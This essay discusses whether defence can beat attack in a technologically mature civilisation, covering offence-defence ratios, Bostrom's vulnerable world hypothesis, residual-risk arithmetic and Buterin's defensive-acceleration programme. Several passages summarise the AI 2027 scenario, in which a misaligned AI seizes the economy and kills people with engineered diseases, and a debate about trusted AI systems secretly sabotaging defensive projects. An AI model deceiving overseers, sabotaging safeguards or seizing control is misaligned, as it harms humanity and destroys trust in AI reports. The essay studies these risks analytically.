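# Attack and defence at technological maturity, and the risk that remains from advanced AI

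## The question and the ideas it depends on

Technological maturity is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for the state of a civilisation that has developed nearly every capability physics allows. Its weapons would be about as good as possible, and so would its shields, sensors and medicine. People who study humanity's long-term future disagree about how safe such a civilisation would be. Nobody has observed one, so their arguments rest on physical calculations, experiments with present-day technology and a good deal of conjecture.

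The disagreement covers three questions about a technologically mature civilisation. Can it stop physical attacks, including missiles, engineered diseases and replicators (machines or organisms that copy themselves using surrounding material)? Can it stop manipulation, meaning attempts to change what people believe or want by bypassing or exploiting their reasoning? And does advanced artificial intelligence (AI) still threaten it, either because some systems are misaligned (they do not pursue what their overseers intend) or because people use obedient systems as weapons?

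Answering one of these questions tells us little about the others. For example, a wall that stops every projectile and microbe does not protect the people inside from a persuasive message they choose to read. An AI system could attack physically or through persuasion, and it might also operate the wall.

Existential risk, the most serious kind at stake here, is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Because the loss must be permanent, the definition excludes a terrible war from which people later recover. A dictatorship that nobody could ever remove would qualify even if everyone stayed alive, because it would be a case of lock-in, a state of the world that has become practically irreversible.

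### The offence-defence balance

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) traces the idea of a balance between offence and defence to the political scientist Robert Jervis, who proposed it in 1978 as a way to judge how likely states are to go to war. Even a state that wants only to be left alone has reason to arm heavily and strike early when conquest is easy, but it can protect itself without frightening its neighbours when territory is easy to hold.

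The term "offence-defence balance" often covers two separate questions. The first is how much a defender must spend to cancel each dollar an attacker spends. The second is whether a side does better by striking or by waiting, given the forces already built. A state with cheap defences can still have a strong incentive to strike first if an enemy could easily destroy its weapons on the ground. For a technologically mature civilisation, the cost of security matters most, and the working definition of the balance is based on it. A situation is offence-dominant when attacking is cheaper than defending for the same stakes, and defence-dominant when defending is cheaper.

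In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, the political scientists Glaser and Kaufmann define the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. They were answering critics who held that offense-defense theory had no agreed definition of the balance and that nobody could measure it. Suppose a defender has spent $10 million on defending a border. If an attacker needs $30 million to break through, the ratio is 3, and the defender spends about 33 cents to offset each dollar the attacker spends. If the attacker needs only $2 million, the ratio is 0.2, and the defender spends $5 to offset each dollar.

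An attacker breaks through when its budget exceeds the defender's budget multiplied by the ratio, so the ratio alone does not decide who wins. An attacker with four times the defender's budget gets in even at a ratio of 3, and one with a tenth of the defender's budget fails even at 0.2. Garfinkel and Dafoe use simple models in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* to argue that the ratio may also shift as both budgets grow.

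The number of targets can matter as much as either side's budget. Suppose there are a hundred equally valuable cities, each with a ratio of 3, and an attacker needs to break into only one. Spending $1 to protect each city costs the defender $100, while the attacker can break into any one of them for $3, so the ratio for the whole campaign is 0.03. If a single sensor network or vaccine protects every city at once, the defender pays only once and the ratio rises again. Similar considerations appear on both sides of debates about cyberattack. Lohn collected nine arguments for an attacker's advantage, including the freedom to choose whom to strike, and nine for a defender's advantage, including the attacker's need to get through every layer of protection.

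Measurements are scarce and crude. Military planners have a rule of thumb that an invading force must be three times the size of the defending one, but this compares only the size of forces and has many exceptions. For offensive cyber operations, Lohn cites cost estimates that differ by a factor of a million. He also notes that writers use "the balance" for different things, including the damage attacks do, the stability of relations between rivals and the leverage a weak state gains over a strong one. He concludes that defining a single offence-defence balance is probably neither feasible nor desirable. In *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) extend the concept from pairs of states to society as a whole. They reach a similar view of AI, that the same system can favour attack in one domain and defence in another.

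So anyone who claims that defence wins at maturity needs to specify the weapon, the target and the attacker's aim. The aim is easy to overlook. Glaser and Kaufmann defined their ratio for an attacker who wants to take territory, and who therefore has to reach it, win it and hold it. An attacker who wants only to destroy can avoid most of that expense, and destruction is enough for an existential catastrophe.

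A greater offensive advantage is also not always worse for states, at least in theory. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. Their welfare is highest when defence has a large advantage, because they then need few arms to keep the peace. As the advantage shifts towards offence, their welfare falls and then rises again, so it is lowest somewhere between the two extremes. This result concerns the welfare of states, and it gives little reassurance where losing one war would end everything.

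### What technological maturity leaves open

Bostrom (2013) defines technological maturity as economic productivity and control over nature close to the maximum that anyone could feasibly reach. Today a new weapon can upset a stable balance between attack and defence, and a new countermeasure can restore it. Near technological maturity, few such inventions remain to be made, so whatever balance holds then will tend to persist.

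That could be good or bad news. In the bad case, described in Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), no technology can protect against some weapon and the knowledge of how to make it never disappears, so the world stays vulnerable permanently. The definition of technological maturity doesn't guarantee safety, and Bostrom explicitly allows for cases in which destruction keeps the advantage "even at technological maturity".

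Technological maturity also doesn't guarantee wisdom. It describes what a civilisation can do, and leaders who know how to build a planetary shield might never build one. The civilisation might also have no common leadership, only thousands of rival powers with the same technical knowledge. Those powers could have very unequal resources. One that commands the energy of a whole star and one that lives on a single asteroid could both be mature, and by the arithmetic above the larger could overwhelm the smaller even if attack takes several times the resources of defence.

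Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, calls the unified case a singleton, which he defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the allocation of territory. A world government would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth. Bostrom says a singleton could also be a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that spreads everywhere because its followers reward one another for keeping it. People inside a singleton might pursue aims as varied as those of citizens in a liberal democracy.

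A singleton could end arms races because it would have no rivals, but this would also leave no one outside it to correct its mistakes. When a state ruins itself today, others can overtake it, intervene, take in its emigrants or serve as a better example. These remedies would disappear if there were only one decision-maker. Bostrom adds that surveillance and mind-control technology might make a singleton perpetually stable, in which case a bad one would be locked in. He thinks a singleton is more likely than not to form eventually, but calls the question open.

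### Blocking, deterring and preventing

A defender can protect against a weapon in at least three ways. It can block the attack, so that the attack happens but does no unacceptable harm, as a vaccine does with a virus. It can deter the attack by threatening a punishment that would outweigh the attacker's gains. Or it can prevent the attack by stopping anyone from getting the weapon ready.

Nuclear weapons show that deterrence and prevention can help protect cities even when defences can't block an attack. No state can stop a full-scale missile attack by a major nuclear power, yet large cities have lived under that threat for decades. As Bostrom recounts, strategists widely believe that relations between the United States and the Soviet Union grew more stable by the mid-1960s, once each had a reasonably secure second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing the first blow.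 Missile submarines helped a great deal, because an aggressor had practically no hope of sinking the whole fleet at the outset. Physics also happens to make prevention easier, because a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are difficult and expensive to make.

Deterrence works through the attacker's own reckoning, and a simple inequality shows where it breaks down. Let *G* be what the attacker expects to gain, *L* what it would lose if the victim retaliated, and *p* the probability that retaliation comes. An attacker who weighs costs and benefits holds back when

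*p* × *L* > *G*.

A defender can raise *p* with better investigation and *L* with a larger arsenal. But *L* includes only losses that the attacker cares about. For someone who expects or hopes to die in the attack, *L* is close to zero, so even certain retaliation (*p* = 1) would not deter them. Retaliation also can't deter a replicator whose builder has already died, because nobody is left to punish and the machine has no interests to threaten.

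Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for the people who would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly for it. He argues that deterrence is inadequate against them even if the authorities were certain to catch every one. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, which would be more than 8,000 people in a population of eight billion. The figure is a conjecture that no survey supports, but its exact size matters little if one success is enough to destroy civilisation.

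Only blocking and prevention remain as defences against attackers of this kind. Bostrom uses "preventive policing" to mean watching people closely enough to intercept anyone who begins preparing an act of mass destruction. Whether this can work depends on how long it takes to prepare the weapon, how visible the preparations are, and whether an observer can tell them apart from ordinary activity. His extreme example is a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI software checks the feed for suspicious behaviour. He estimates that monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of world economic output if the price fell to about $140 per person per year. He says almost nothing about the potential downsides, but warns readers not to infer that he thinks the objections are weak.

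Policing also doesn't stop a state that sees everything its citizens do from starting a war itself, so preventing attacks by states requires some authority or agreement above them. Blocking avoids most of these difficulties because the defender doesn't need to know who the attacker is or what the attacker wants. Much of the argument about mature civilisations therefore depends on whether blocking is physically possible and what resources it would take.

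### How a small risk adds up

Suppose a mature civilisation has put every defence it knows of in place. The risk per unit of time that remains is its residual risk. Call it *r* per century. The chance of getting through one century is then 1 − *r*. If *r* stays constant, and each century's luck is independent of the luck before it, the chance of getting through *n* centuries is

(1 − *r*)^*n*.

| Residual risk per century | Survival over 10 centuries | Over 100 centuries | Over 1,000 centuries |
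|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.001% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

A risk of 1% per century leaves about a one in 23,000 chance of surviving 1,000 centuries, though it may seem mild over a human lifetime. At 0.001% per century, the chance is about 99%. As a rough guide, survival becomes doubtful once the number of centuries approaches 1/*r*, where *r* is the risk per century.

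Any defence must therefore be extremely reliable. If there are ten attacks per century, each able to end civilisation if it gets through, a defence that fails once in a thousand attacks leaves *r* at about 1%. To bring *r* down to 0.001%, it can fail only once in a million attacks, so showing that a defence usually works is far from enough.

The formula holds only if *r* stays constant. If the risk began at 1% and halved every century, the chance of surviving forever would be about 98%, because the risks across all centuries would add up to only about 2%. Long-term survival therefore depends heavily on whether risk keeps falling towards zero or levels off above it. The philosopher David Thorstad has used the way risk compounds over centuries to question how much humanity gains by lowering the risk in a single century.

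Some dangers might come only once. If the arrival of very powerful AI carried a single risk *q*, and AI added nothing to the risk afterwards, the chance of surviving *n* centuries would be (1 − *q*) × (1 − *r*)^*n*, where *r* is the risk per century. With *q* at 10% and *r* at 0.001%, that is about 89% over 1,000 centuries. These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured *q* or *r*. The dispute about AI is largely over whether it contributes to *q* alone or to *r* as well.

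### The main positions

Some writers expect defence to win once both sides have the best technology, at least against physical attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe's models give this view some support for ground invasions and attacks on software, the two cases they cover. Others think some attacks will always take fewer resources than any defence. The best-known statement of that worry is Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, that at some level of technology civilisation is extremely likely to be devastated unless policing and global governance become far stronger than they are now. The hypothesis is not specifically about technological maturity, and Bostrom leaves open whether it is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

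Others accept that people may be able to defend their bodies and territory but doubt that they can defend their minds. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, for example, treats manipulation as a separate problem from physical security.

The more hopeful position on AI is that the danger lies in the transition, because once aligned systems guard the world, a new misaligned system would face opponents with far greater resources. Bostrom has described the arrival of machine superintelligence as a one-off risk of this sort. Steven Byrnes and Seth Herd, who both write on AI alignment, are less sure that well-behaved AI systems could protect the world from uncontrolled or misused ones, though they focus mainly on the years soon after such systems arrive.

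## The view that defence wins when both sides have the best technology

People who expect defence to win at technological maturity argue that some of an attacker's familiar advantages exist only while technology is still changing, and that these shrink as both sides approach the limits of what physics allows. They do not claim that defence has usually taken few resources. They draw on simple mathematical models, the example of encryption and a disputed reading of history.

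### Why maturity might help the defender

Many attacks succeed because the weapon or method is new and the attacker can exploit it before anyone finds a way to counter it. In a mature civilisation, both sides would already know of nearly every feasible weapon, so defenders could prepare for all of them in advance. Defenders would also have no new technology to come, but this should hurt them less than attackers because defenders are the ones who have to react to new weapons. An attacker could still choose an unexpected time or place, and defenders might know about a weapon without having a way to counter it.

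Defenders may also have more resources in total, because nearly everyone has an interest in stopping an attack meant to destroy civilisation. Suppose defenders control 99% of the world's resources and attackers control 1%. If both sides spent everything, defence would hold unless it cost more than $99 to cancel each dollar of attack. Greater resources can therefore make up for a balance that strongly favours attack, provided that the defenders cooperate and don't have to guard many targets separately. Software comes close to meeting these conditions, because one fix can protect every copy of a program. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, notes in *Does the digital security equilibrium hold under AI?* that security companies commonly publish their fixes for everyone to use.

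Encryption is the best example of a mature defence that takes far less work than attack. A cipher scrambles a message using a secret key of *n* binary digits. Someone without the key may have to try up to 2^*n* possibilities, so each extra digit doubles the attacker's work while adding almost nothing to the defender's. A phone can scramble a message with a 128-digit key in a fraction of a second, but a computer that tried a billion billion keys per second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all, nearly 800 times the age of the universe.

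That calculation assumes there is no shortcut to breaking the cipher, which nobody has proved for the ciphers in everyday use. Large quantum computers would break much of today's public-key encryption, though cryptographers have designed replacements. Attackers can also steal a key or trick its owner. More importantly, the defender in cryptography designs the problem that the attacker must solve, whereas nobody designed human lungs or the atmosphere to resist attack. Active shields, the standing defences against hostile replicators proposed by the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, would have to work without any comparable mathematical advantage.

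### How the balance shifts as both sides spend more

A wall along half a border gives little protection, because invaders can go around it. Extending it along the whole border doubles the cost but much more than doubles the protection. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France built along part of its eastern border before the Second World War. The line did not cover the Belgian frontier, partly because of the cost, and Germany's invasion plan exploited the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France's defence would have done notably better if both countries had spent twice as much.

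Their model of an invasion shows how this works. Suppose an attacker can strike at any of ten points along a front, and each side can usefully deploy at most one division at each point. To break through at a point, the attacker needs twice the defender's strength there. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly, while the attacker concentrates its own.

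If each side has one division, the attacker sends its whole division to one point, where it meets a tenth of a division. By the model's formula, the equivalent of 0.8 of a division gets through. If each side has three divisions, 1.2 get through, so growth in both forces has helped the attacker. With four divisions each, the amount falls back to 0.8. With five each, nothing gets through, because the defender now has half a division at every point and the attacker can fit only one division at each. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

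They find the same pattern in the search for software flaws. An attacker wants a "zero day", a flaw that it has discovered and the defender has not. To illustrate, suppose a program contains 100 flaws and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability *x*. The attacker can use a flaw if it finds it, with probability *x*, and the defender misses it, with probability 1 − *x*. The expected number of usable flaws is therefore

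100*x*(1 − *x*).

| Probability that each side finds a given flaw (*x*) | Expected usable flaws | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 99.99% |
| 0.5 | 25 | almost 100% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 99.99% |
| 0.99 | about 1 | 63% |
| 0.999 | about 0.1 | 10% |

The attacker finds few flaws when neither side searches much. When both search thoroughly, the defender has already repaired most of the flaws the attacker finds. The attacker does best between these extremes, at *x* = 0.5.

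The last column matters if one flaw is enough to do terrible harm. When *x* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the expected number of usable flaws drops by almost two-thirds, but the attacker is still nearly certain to have at least one. That chance falls to about 1% only when both sides find 99.99% of the flaws. A defender that searches harder than the attacker can reach the same low risk by finding a smaller share of the flaws. If the defender finds 99% of flaws and the attacker only 10%, the expected number of usable flaws is 0.1.

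The model assumes that the two sides find flaws independently, that programmers add no new flaws during the search, and that the number of flaws found grows in proportion to effort until none are left. The first assumption is too harsh on the defender if both sides use similar automated tools, because they will tend to find the same flaws, leaving fewer that only the attacker knows about. But programmers keep writing new code, so a defender has to find flaws faster than new ones appear. A richer civilisation may also have more software, cities and territory to protect, and greater spending doesn't improve coverage if the number of weak points grows just as quickly.

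Defence wins at high spending in these models because the defender can eventually cover every point, and full coverage of a point stops nearly all attacks there. Missile defence may not work this way. Suppose the attacker fires *A* missiles and the defender fires *D* interceptors, shared evenly among them. If each interceptor destroys its target with probability *P*, and a missile that survives hits with probability *Q*, the expected number of hits is

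*Q* × *A* × (1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*).

For example, if *P* is 0.5, every surviving missile hits, and the defender fires two interceptors at each missile, then on average a quarter of the missiles get through, or 2.5 out of 10 and 250 out of 1,000. The damage therefore grows when both sides increase their spending in the same proportion. The defender could avoid this only by filling the sky with interceptors so densely that every path was blocked. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt this is possible, because the interceptors would get in one another's way. They think swarms of defensive drones have a better chance, since drones can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn, but they call this far from certain.

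So greater spending helps defence in some kinds of conflict, and the optimistic view is right only if the important conflicts are of that kind. The models of invasion and software search also leave out attacks with pathogens, which Garfinkel and Dafoe list as a subject for later work.

### When neither side has better technology

Today a defender can sometimes make up for a balance that favours attack by having better tools than the attacker. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why this may stop working. The cost of training an AI system to a given standard falls quickly. Training a system to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. Cheaper training lets more people build systems that only rich developers could afford before. The rich developers usually stay ahead,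 because the same savings let them build something better. They can use their lead for defence, for example by finding software flaws before anyone with a weaker system does.

A performance ceiling removes that lead, because the leader stops improving while everyone else catches up. Programs that recognise handwritten digits, for example, have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a developer with a thousand times the budget can hardly do better. Pilz and colleagues argue that the offence-defence balance may then be "particularly decisive", because defenders may no longer have better technology to make up for a balance that favours attack. They suggest that even a very capable predictor of protein behaviour might fail to find cures for toxic agents that someone designed with a somewhat weaker one.

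Technological maturity is, in effect, a performance ceiling for every technology at once. This extends Pilz and colleagues' argument well beyond the AI systems they discuss, but the reasoning carries over. If everyone has the best possible weapons and shields, safety depends on how the two compare and how much of each people can afford. Quantity could still favour the defender. They note that a rich developer at the ceiling can run more copies of its systems, or run them faster. That helps protect against a small group of terrorists, but much less against a rival power of similar size.

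### The historical record

The writer Maxwell Tabarrok has argued that history gives little reason to expect large changes in the balance between attack and defence. Computing became about ten million times cheaper after the 1970s, and terrorists and criminals gained access to more computing power than IBM had once produced. Cyberattacks did not overwhelm the internet, nor did defences eliminate them, though someone who knew in advance how cheap computing would become might have predicted either outcome. US military spending on cybersecurity grew by about 4% a year between 1980 and 2020, which Tabarrok considers roughly in line with economic growth and the rising share of the economy that is online.

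He makes a similar argument about war. Estimated conflict deaths per head of world population from 1400 to 2013 vary greatly from year to year but show almost no long-run trend, although weapons changed from swords to tanks and aircraft. He also notes that reading a human genome became about a million times cheaper without any noticeable rise in biological attacks. He tentatively suggests that this is because attackers have to defend themselves too. An invader must hold what it conquers and a hacker must protect its own computers, so a technology that favours attack or defence may not change who wins.

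But these figures don't measure the offence-defence balance. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, a reply to Tabarrok, points out that strong defences can make wars longer and therefore deadlier. The First World War is the usual example. The reply suggests looking at territory instead. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30% of the world's land, whereas the four most powerful groups of 100,000 years ago must have controlled far less than 1%. That looks like a long record of successful conquest, though groups also grow by settlement and agreement.

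Encryption has shifted the balance a long way towards defence. During the Second World War, elite teams worked to protect and to break Germany's Enigma messages, and the codebreakers often won. Today anyone can download free software whose encryption probably no government can break directly. Without that change, businesses would have put far less of value online. Losses might still have been just as small a share of the internet economy, and the balance would then have looked just as stable.

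Martin's explanation for the absence of a digital catastrophe is also less reassuring than Tabarrok's. Two attacks within six weeks in 2017, one from North Korea and one from Russia, caused over $10 billion of damage, but official statistics in most developed countries attribute no deaths to cyberattacks. Martin agrees that offence has never gained comprehensive superiority over defence, but he thinks catastrophe was also avoided because people refused to trust computers entirely with human safety. When Britain's air traffic control system failed in August 2023, every plane already in the air landed safely because crews and controllers had backup communications and could fly manually. He adds that only a few states could carry out the most devastating attacks, and they weighed the consequences. He thinks AI is weakening this last protection by making powerful attacks cheaper. It might disappear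 entirely at technological maturity.

The more serious problem with the historical argument is that a short period of offensive advantage can be enough to destroy a society. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* notes that many societies were conquered or wiped out, and that any limits their conquerors later faced did not help them. The long-run average would also look stable right up to a war that killed everyone, and no one would survive to record that war.

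The same reply questions whether Tabarrok's explanation applies to AI. Human attackers fear their own weapons because they share their victims' weaknesses. An AI system that no longer needed human workers could poison the atmosphere with little danger to itself, because it doesn't breathe. The reply adds that the deadliest wars have become deadlier. It says conflicts that killed more than 100 people per 100,000 were unknown before 1600 but have occurred several times a century since. One reader objected that wars may have spread to more countries at once without becoming more destructive for each country involved. Even the Second World War killed only about 3% of humanity.

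### The balance on the way to maturity

These replies show that the balance at maturity is a separate question from the balance on the way there. A world could be very safe at maturity and still have a poor chance of reaching it. In the software example, raising *x* from 0.1 to 0.5 for both sides nearly triples the number of usable flaws, even though further progress would remove almost all of them.

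The two balances affect long-term survival differently. An offensive advantage that ended at maturity would pose a one-off risk, while one that lasted would add to the residual risk in every later century. History provides evidence only about the period before maturity, because there has never been a case where both sides had run out of things to invent.

The order in which technologies arrive also matters far more before technological maturity than once it is reached. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. If defenders can find 99% of them while attackers can still find only half, the expected number of usable flaws is 0.5. If both sides can find half, it is 25. This is the basic reason for trying to develop defensive technologies first.

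### Defensive acceleration

The best-known programme of this kind comes from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. He first presented it in *My techno-optimism* (2023), written in the weeks after the investor Marc Andreessen published a manifesto calling for renewed enthusiasm about technology. Buterin shares much of that enthusiasm but fears that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could destroy humanity or permanently take away its power. In *d/acc* (2025) he describes the programme as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He wants to speed up technology in general while giving priority to technologies that are better for protecting people than for harming them, and to avoid leaving control of them to a single authority.

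He applied the idea in a reply to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In its worse ending, a misaligned AI called Consensus-1 gains control of the world's economy. In 2030 it quietly infects almost everyone with engineered diseases, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors. Buterin (2025) objects in *My response to AI 2027* that the attacker gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. Yet in the same scenario, cancer and ageing are cured by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install air filters, germ-killing lamps and disease sensors in buildings.

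Buterin estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate warning of infection by a factor of 3 and a simple boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these give a factor of 18. If each infected person would otherwise infect 15 others, they would then infect fewer than one on average, and the disease would die out. The factors are rough guesses, and multiplying them is valid only if each measure works equally well when the others are in place. Buterin accepts that an all-out biological war would still be extremely dangerous, but argues that a high chance of even partial failure might deter an AI from attacking if it already had a powerful position to lose.

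He also expects defence to win eventually in software, because developers will be able to find every important flaw before they release a program. Some flaws will remain, because people will still misjudge what they want a program to do and will tolerate errors where little is at stake, but he thinks the systems that keep people alive can be made secure. His evidence is a fall in flaws per thousand lines of code, which he took from a survey generated by an AI research tool. This is weak support for a claim that he admits is more optimistic than expert opinion.

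Buterin thinks successful defence depends on three conditions. Consensus-1 must not already control the organisations responsible for physical security, be able to disable everyone's defences by hacking, or dominate public information so completely that nobody wants to prepare. He concludes that defence is unrealistic mainly when one actor gets far ahead of everyone else. He therefore wants advanced technology to spread widely enough to preserve a balance of power, though he also supports slowing the development of superintelligent AI.

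Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that careful preparation could defeat any particular attack, including one with bioweapons, if a friendly AI of similar ability helped. But he objects that there might be no such AI. In the scenario's worse ending, all the leading systems are misaligned and people trust them, so the systems that design the air filters and sensors are the ones planning the attack. They could fund many impressive defensive projects and neglect the few that would stop them. The AI researcher Abram Demski made much the same point in the discussion that followed.

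Tom Davidson, who also took part, was more hopeful that people could catch such sabotage. He suggested asking an AI for its fifty best ideas for defence, asking human experts for theirs, and treating a serious omission by the AI as a warning. Kokotajlo replied that employees would struggle to tell, and to agree on, whether a questionable choice of projects was sabotage. He also feared that aligned systems would lose if they were six months behind, while Davidson thought a delay of that length would matter little because building physical infrastructure takes years. These disagreements concern the period before technological maturity. Neither of them gave a reason to think that air filters or secure software would fail against an attacker with equally good technology and no head start.

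### Defence-dominance as a goal

Some critics think defence-dominance should not be a goal. A 2026 essay from The Course Correct criticises "naive defensive acceleration", its term for the belief that safety comes mainly from building defensive technology. Like Lohn, the essay rejects the idea of a single offence-defence balance, because each pair of rivals has a separate balance for each aim, and that balance depends on who attacks.

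In the essay's invented example, a flat, exposed country must spend $3 on attack to overcome each $1 that its mountainous neighbour spends on defence, so the neighbour is well protected. But the neighbour needs only $1 to overcome each $6 of the flat country's defences. Both countries therefore do better by attacking. Attack is expensive for the flat country, but defence costs it twice as much. The neighbour has an advantage in both, but its advantage in attack is twice as large. Multiplying the two ratios of attack spending to defence spending, 3 and 1/6, gives 1/2, and a product below 1 means that both sides have reason to strike.

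Suppose the flat country then builds border walls that raise the cost of attacking it to $1 for each $1 of defence. The product rises to 3, and both neighbours now have reason not to invade each other. But a third country has a secret stock of contagious biological weapons, which it has never used because it fears the disease would come back across the border. The walls make that less likely, so they protect the flat country from invasion but make a biological attack on it more likely. A vaccine could also make such an attack more likely if the attacker gave it to its own population first.

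The numbers are made up, and the example needs walls that also keep out disease, but it shows how a defence can remove something that was holding an attacker back. The Course Correct cites missile defences as a real technology that can destabilise relations between rivals, and argues for putting more effort into alliances, investigation and political institutions. It still supports carefully chosen defensive technology, especially against lone terrorists, where there is little doubt about who the attacker is.

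*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model in which states are worst off between the extremes of offensive and defensive advantage. When offence has a large advantage, wars are likely but tend to be short and small. When its advantage is moderate, states must pay for large arsenals to deter one another, and the wars that still happen are large. A programme to strengthen defence could therefore leave states worse off if it stopped halfway, unless the short wars it prevented would have killed everyone.

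Technological maturity would end the uncertainty about which technology comes next, but each kind of weapon would still have its own balance between attack and defence. A civilisation might be able to stop every missile and still have no affordable protection against a pathogen, and an attacker who wanted only to destroy would choose the pathogen.

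## The view that some attacks will always be cheaper than defence

Bostrom explains the vulnerable world hypothesis by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has drawn many balls but no black one so far, which Bostrom puts down to luck, not careful policy.

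### Easy nukes

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a nuclear bomb turned out to require material that is very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

Szilard might have tried to keep the discovery secret, but others would soon have made it too, and he could hardly have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. A government could have banned nuclear physics, and the ban would have made clever people wonder what the government was hiding. It could have confiscated glass and batteries, but probably only after several cities had been destroyed, and some people would have kept a supply. In Bostrom's optimistic version, people abandon the cities and live under constant surveillance without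 glass or electricity. In the pessimistic version, society collapses until nobody can build a bomb any more, and the danger returns whenever the survivors relearn how to make glass and generate electricity.

Bombs that destroy one city at a time would probably not kill a scattered population. But they would still pose an existential risk, because a civilisation that collapsed every time it rediscovered electricity would lose most of its potential for good, even with millions of people alive.

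The formal hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is Bostrom's name for a world with three features:

- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for small groups to do things that more than 99% of the population strongly oppose.
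- No reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems when vital national interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few belong to the undeterrable apocalyptic residual.

"Devastation" here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in world economic output for over a decade. Humanity could recover from either. Bostrom also describes a stronger version of the hypothesis, in which the default result is an existential catastrophe. Evidence for the weaker version does not necessarily support the stronger one.

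### Four kinds of vulnerability

Easy nukes are Bostrom's example of a Type-1 vulnerability, in which individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction too easily. Whether something counts as one depends on both how easy the harm is to cause and how great it is. Most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, but civilisation would probably last only a few years if the same people could spend that year making a disease that kills billions after a single release.

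In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors have strong incentives to do something devastating. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which submarines were easy to track, missile launches were hard to detect, and one nuclear explosion could destroy other warheads over a much wider area. Whichever side struck first would then have suffered fairly little damage, or might have believed it would, and fear alone could have started a nuclear war.

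Type-2b covers damage that nobody intends but almost everybody contributes to. The example is a planet whose climate responds several times more strongly to carbon dioxide than ours, so ordinary driving and farming cause 15 or 20 degrees of warming instead of about three.

Finally, a Type-0 vulnerability is a hidden risk of accident in a technology that even well-coordinated people would have chosen to use. Bostrom's example is a particle physics experiment that starts converting the Earth into an exotic form of matter. Physicists have calculated that the chance is negligible, but calculations can be wrong. Scientists predicted that the American nuclear test Castle Bravo in 1954 would yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute.

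Technological maturity would change this list. Accidents like Castle Bravo should become rare once people have tried nearly everything, and a civilisation with excellent control over nature could probably repair its climate. The dangers most likely to last are weapons that a few people can use and weapons that give an advantage to whoever strikes first.

### Why one technology could be enough

Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, discusses Bostrom's "technology completion conjecture" that, unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Sandberg notes that no civilisation has the time or resources to build every possible machine; the conjecture only means that a mature civilisation could build any important one if somebody wanted to. So if the urn contains a black ball, a mature civilisation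 either has it or can get it.

Under the same conjecture, that civilisation would have every feasible defence, but no known law of physics guarantees that every weapon has a defence. The scientist Michael Nielsen makes this point in *ASI existential risk* (2025), where he uses "recipe for ruin" to mean a cheap, easily made technology that could end humanity or kill most people. These recipes are an extreme case of Bostrom's black balls, a category that might also include technologies that are expensive and difficult to make.

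The more kinds of weapon are possible, the less likely it is that all of them can be defended against. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there are 20 kinds of attack, and for each there is a 95% chance that physics allows an affordable defence. If those chances are independent, the probability that all 20 attacks have an affordable defence is only 36%. In practice the chances are not independent, because one general precaution, such as living far apart, can protect against many attacks at once.

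Nuclear weapons show how far a weapon's present cost can be from its physical minimum. Nielsen (2023) calculates in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that the energy in a one-kilotonne explosion would cost roughly $50,000 if bought as electricity. One large American bomb costs less, at about $8,000 per kilotonne. Bostrom warns against research into enriching uranium with lasers because it could make bomb material easier to produce. A mature civilisation would presumably know the cheapest possible way to produce it.

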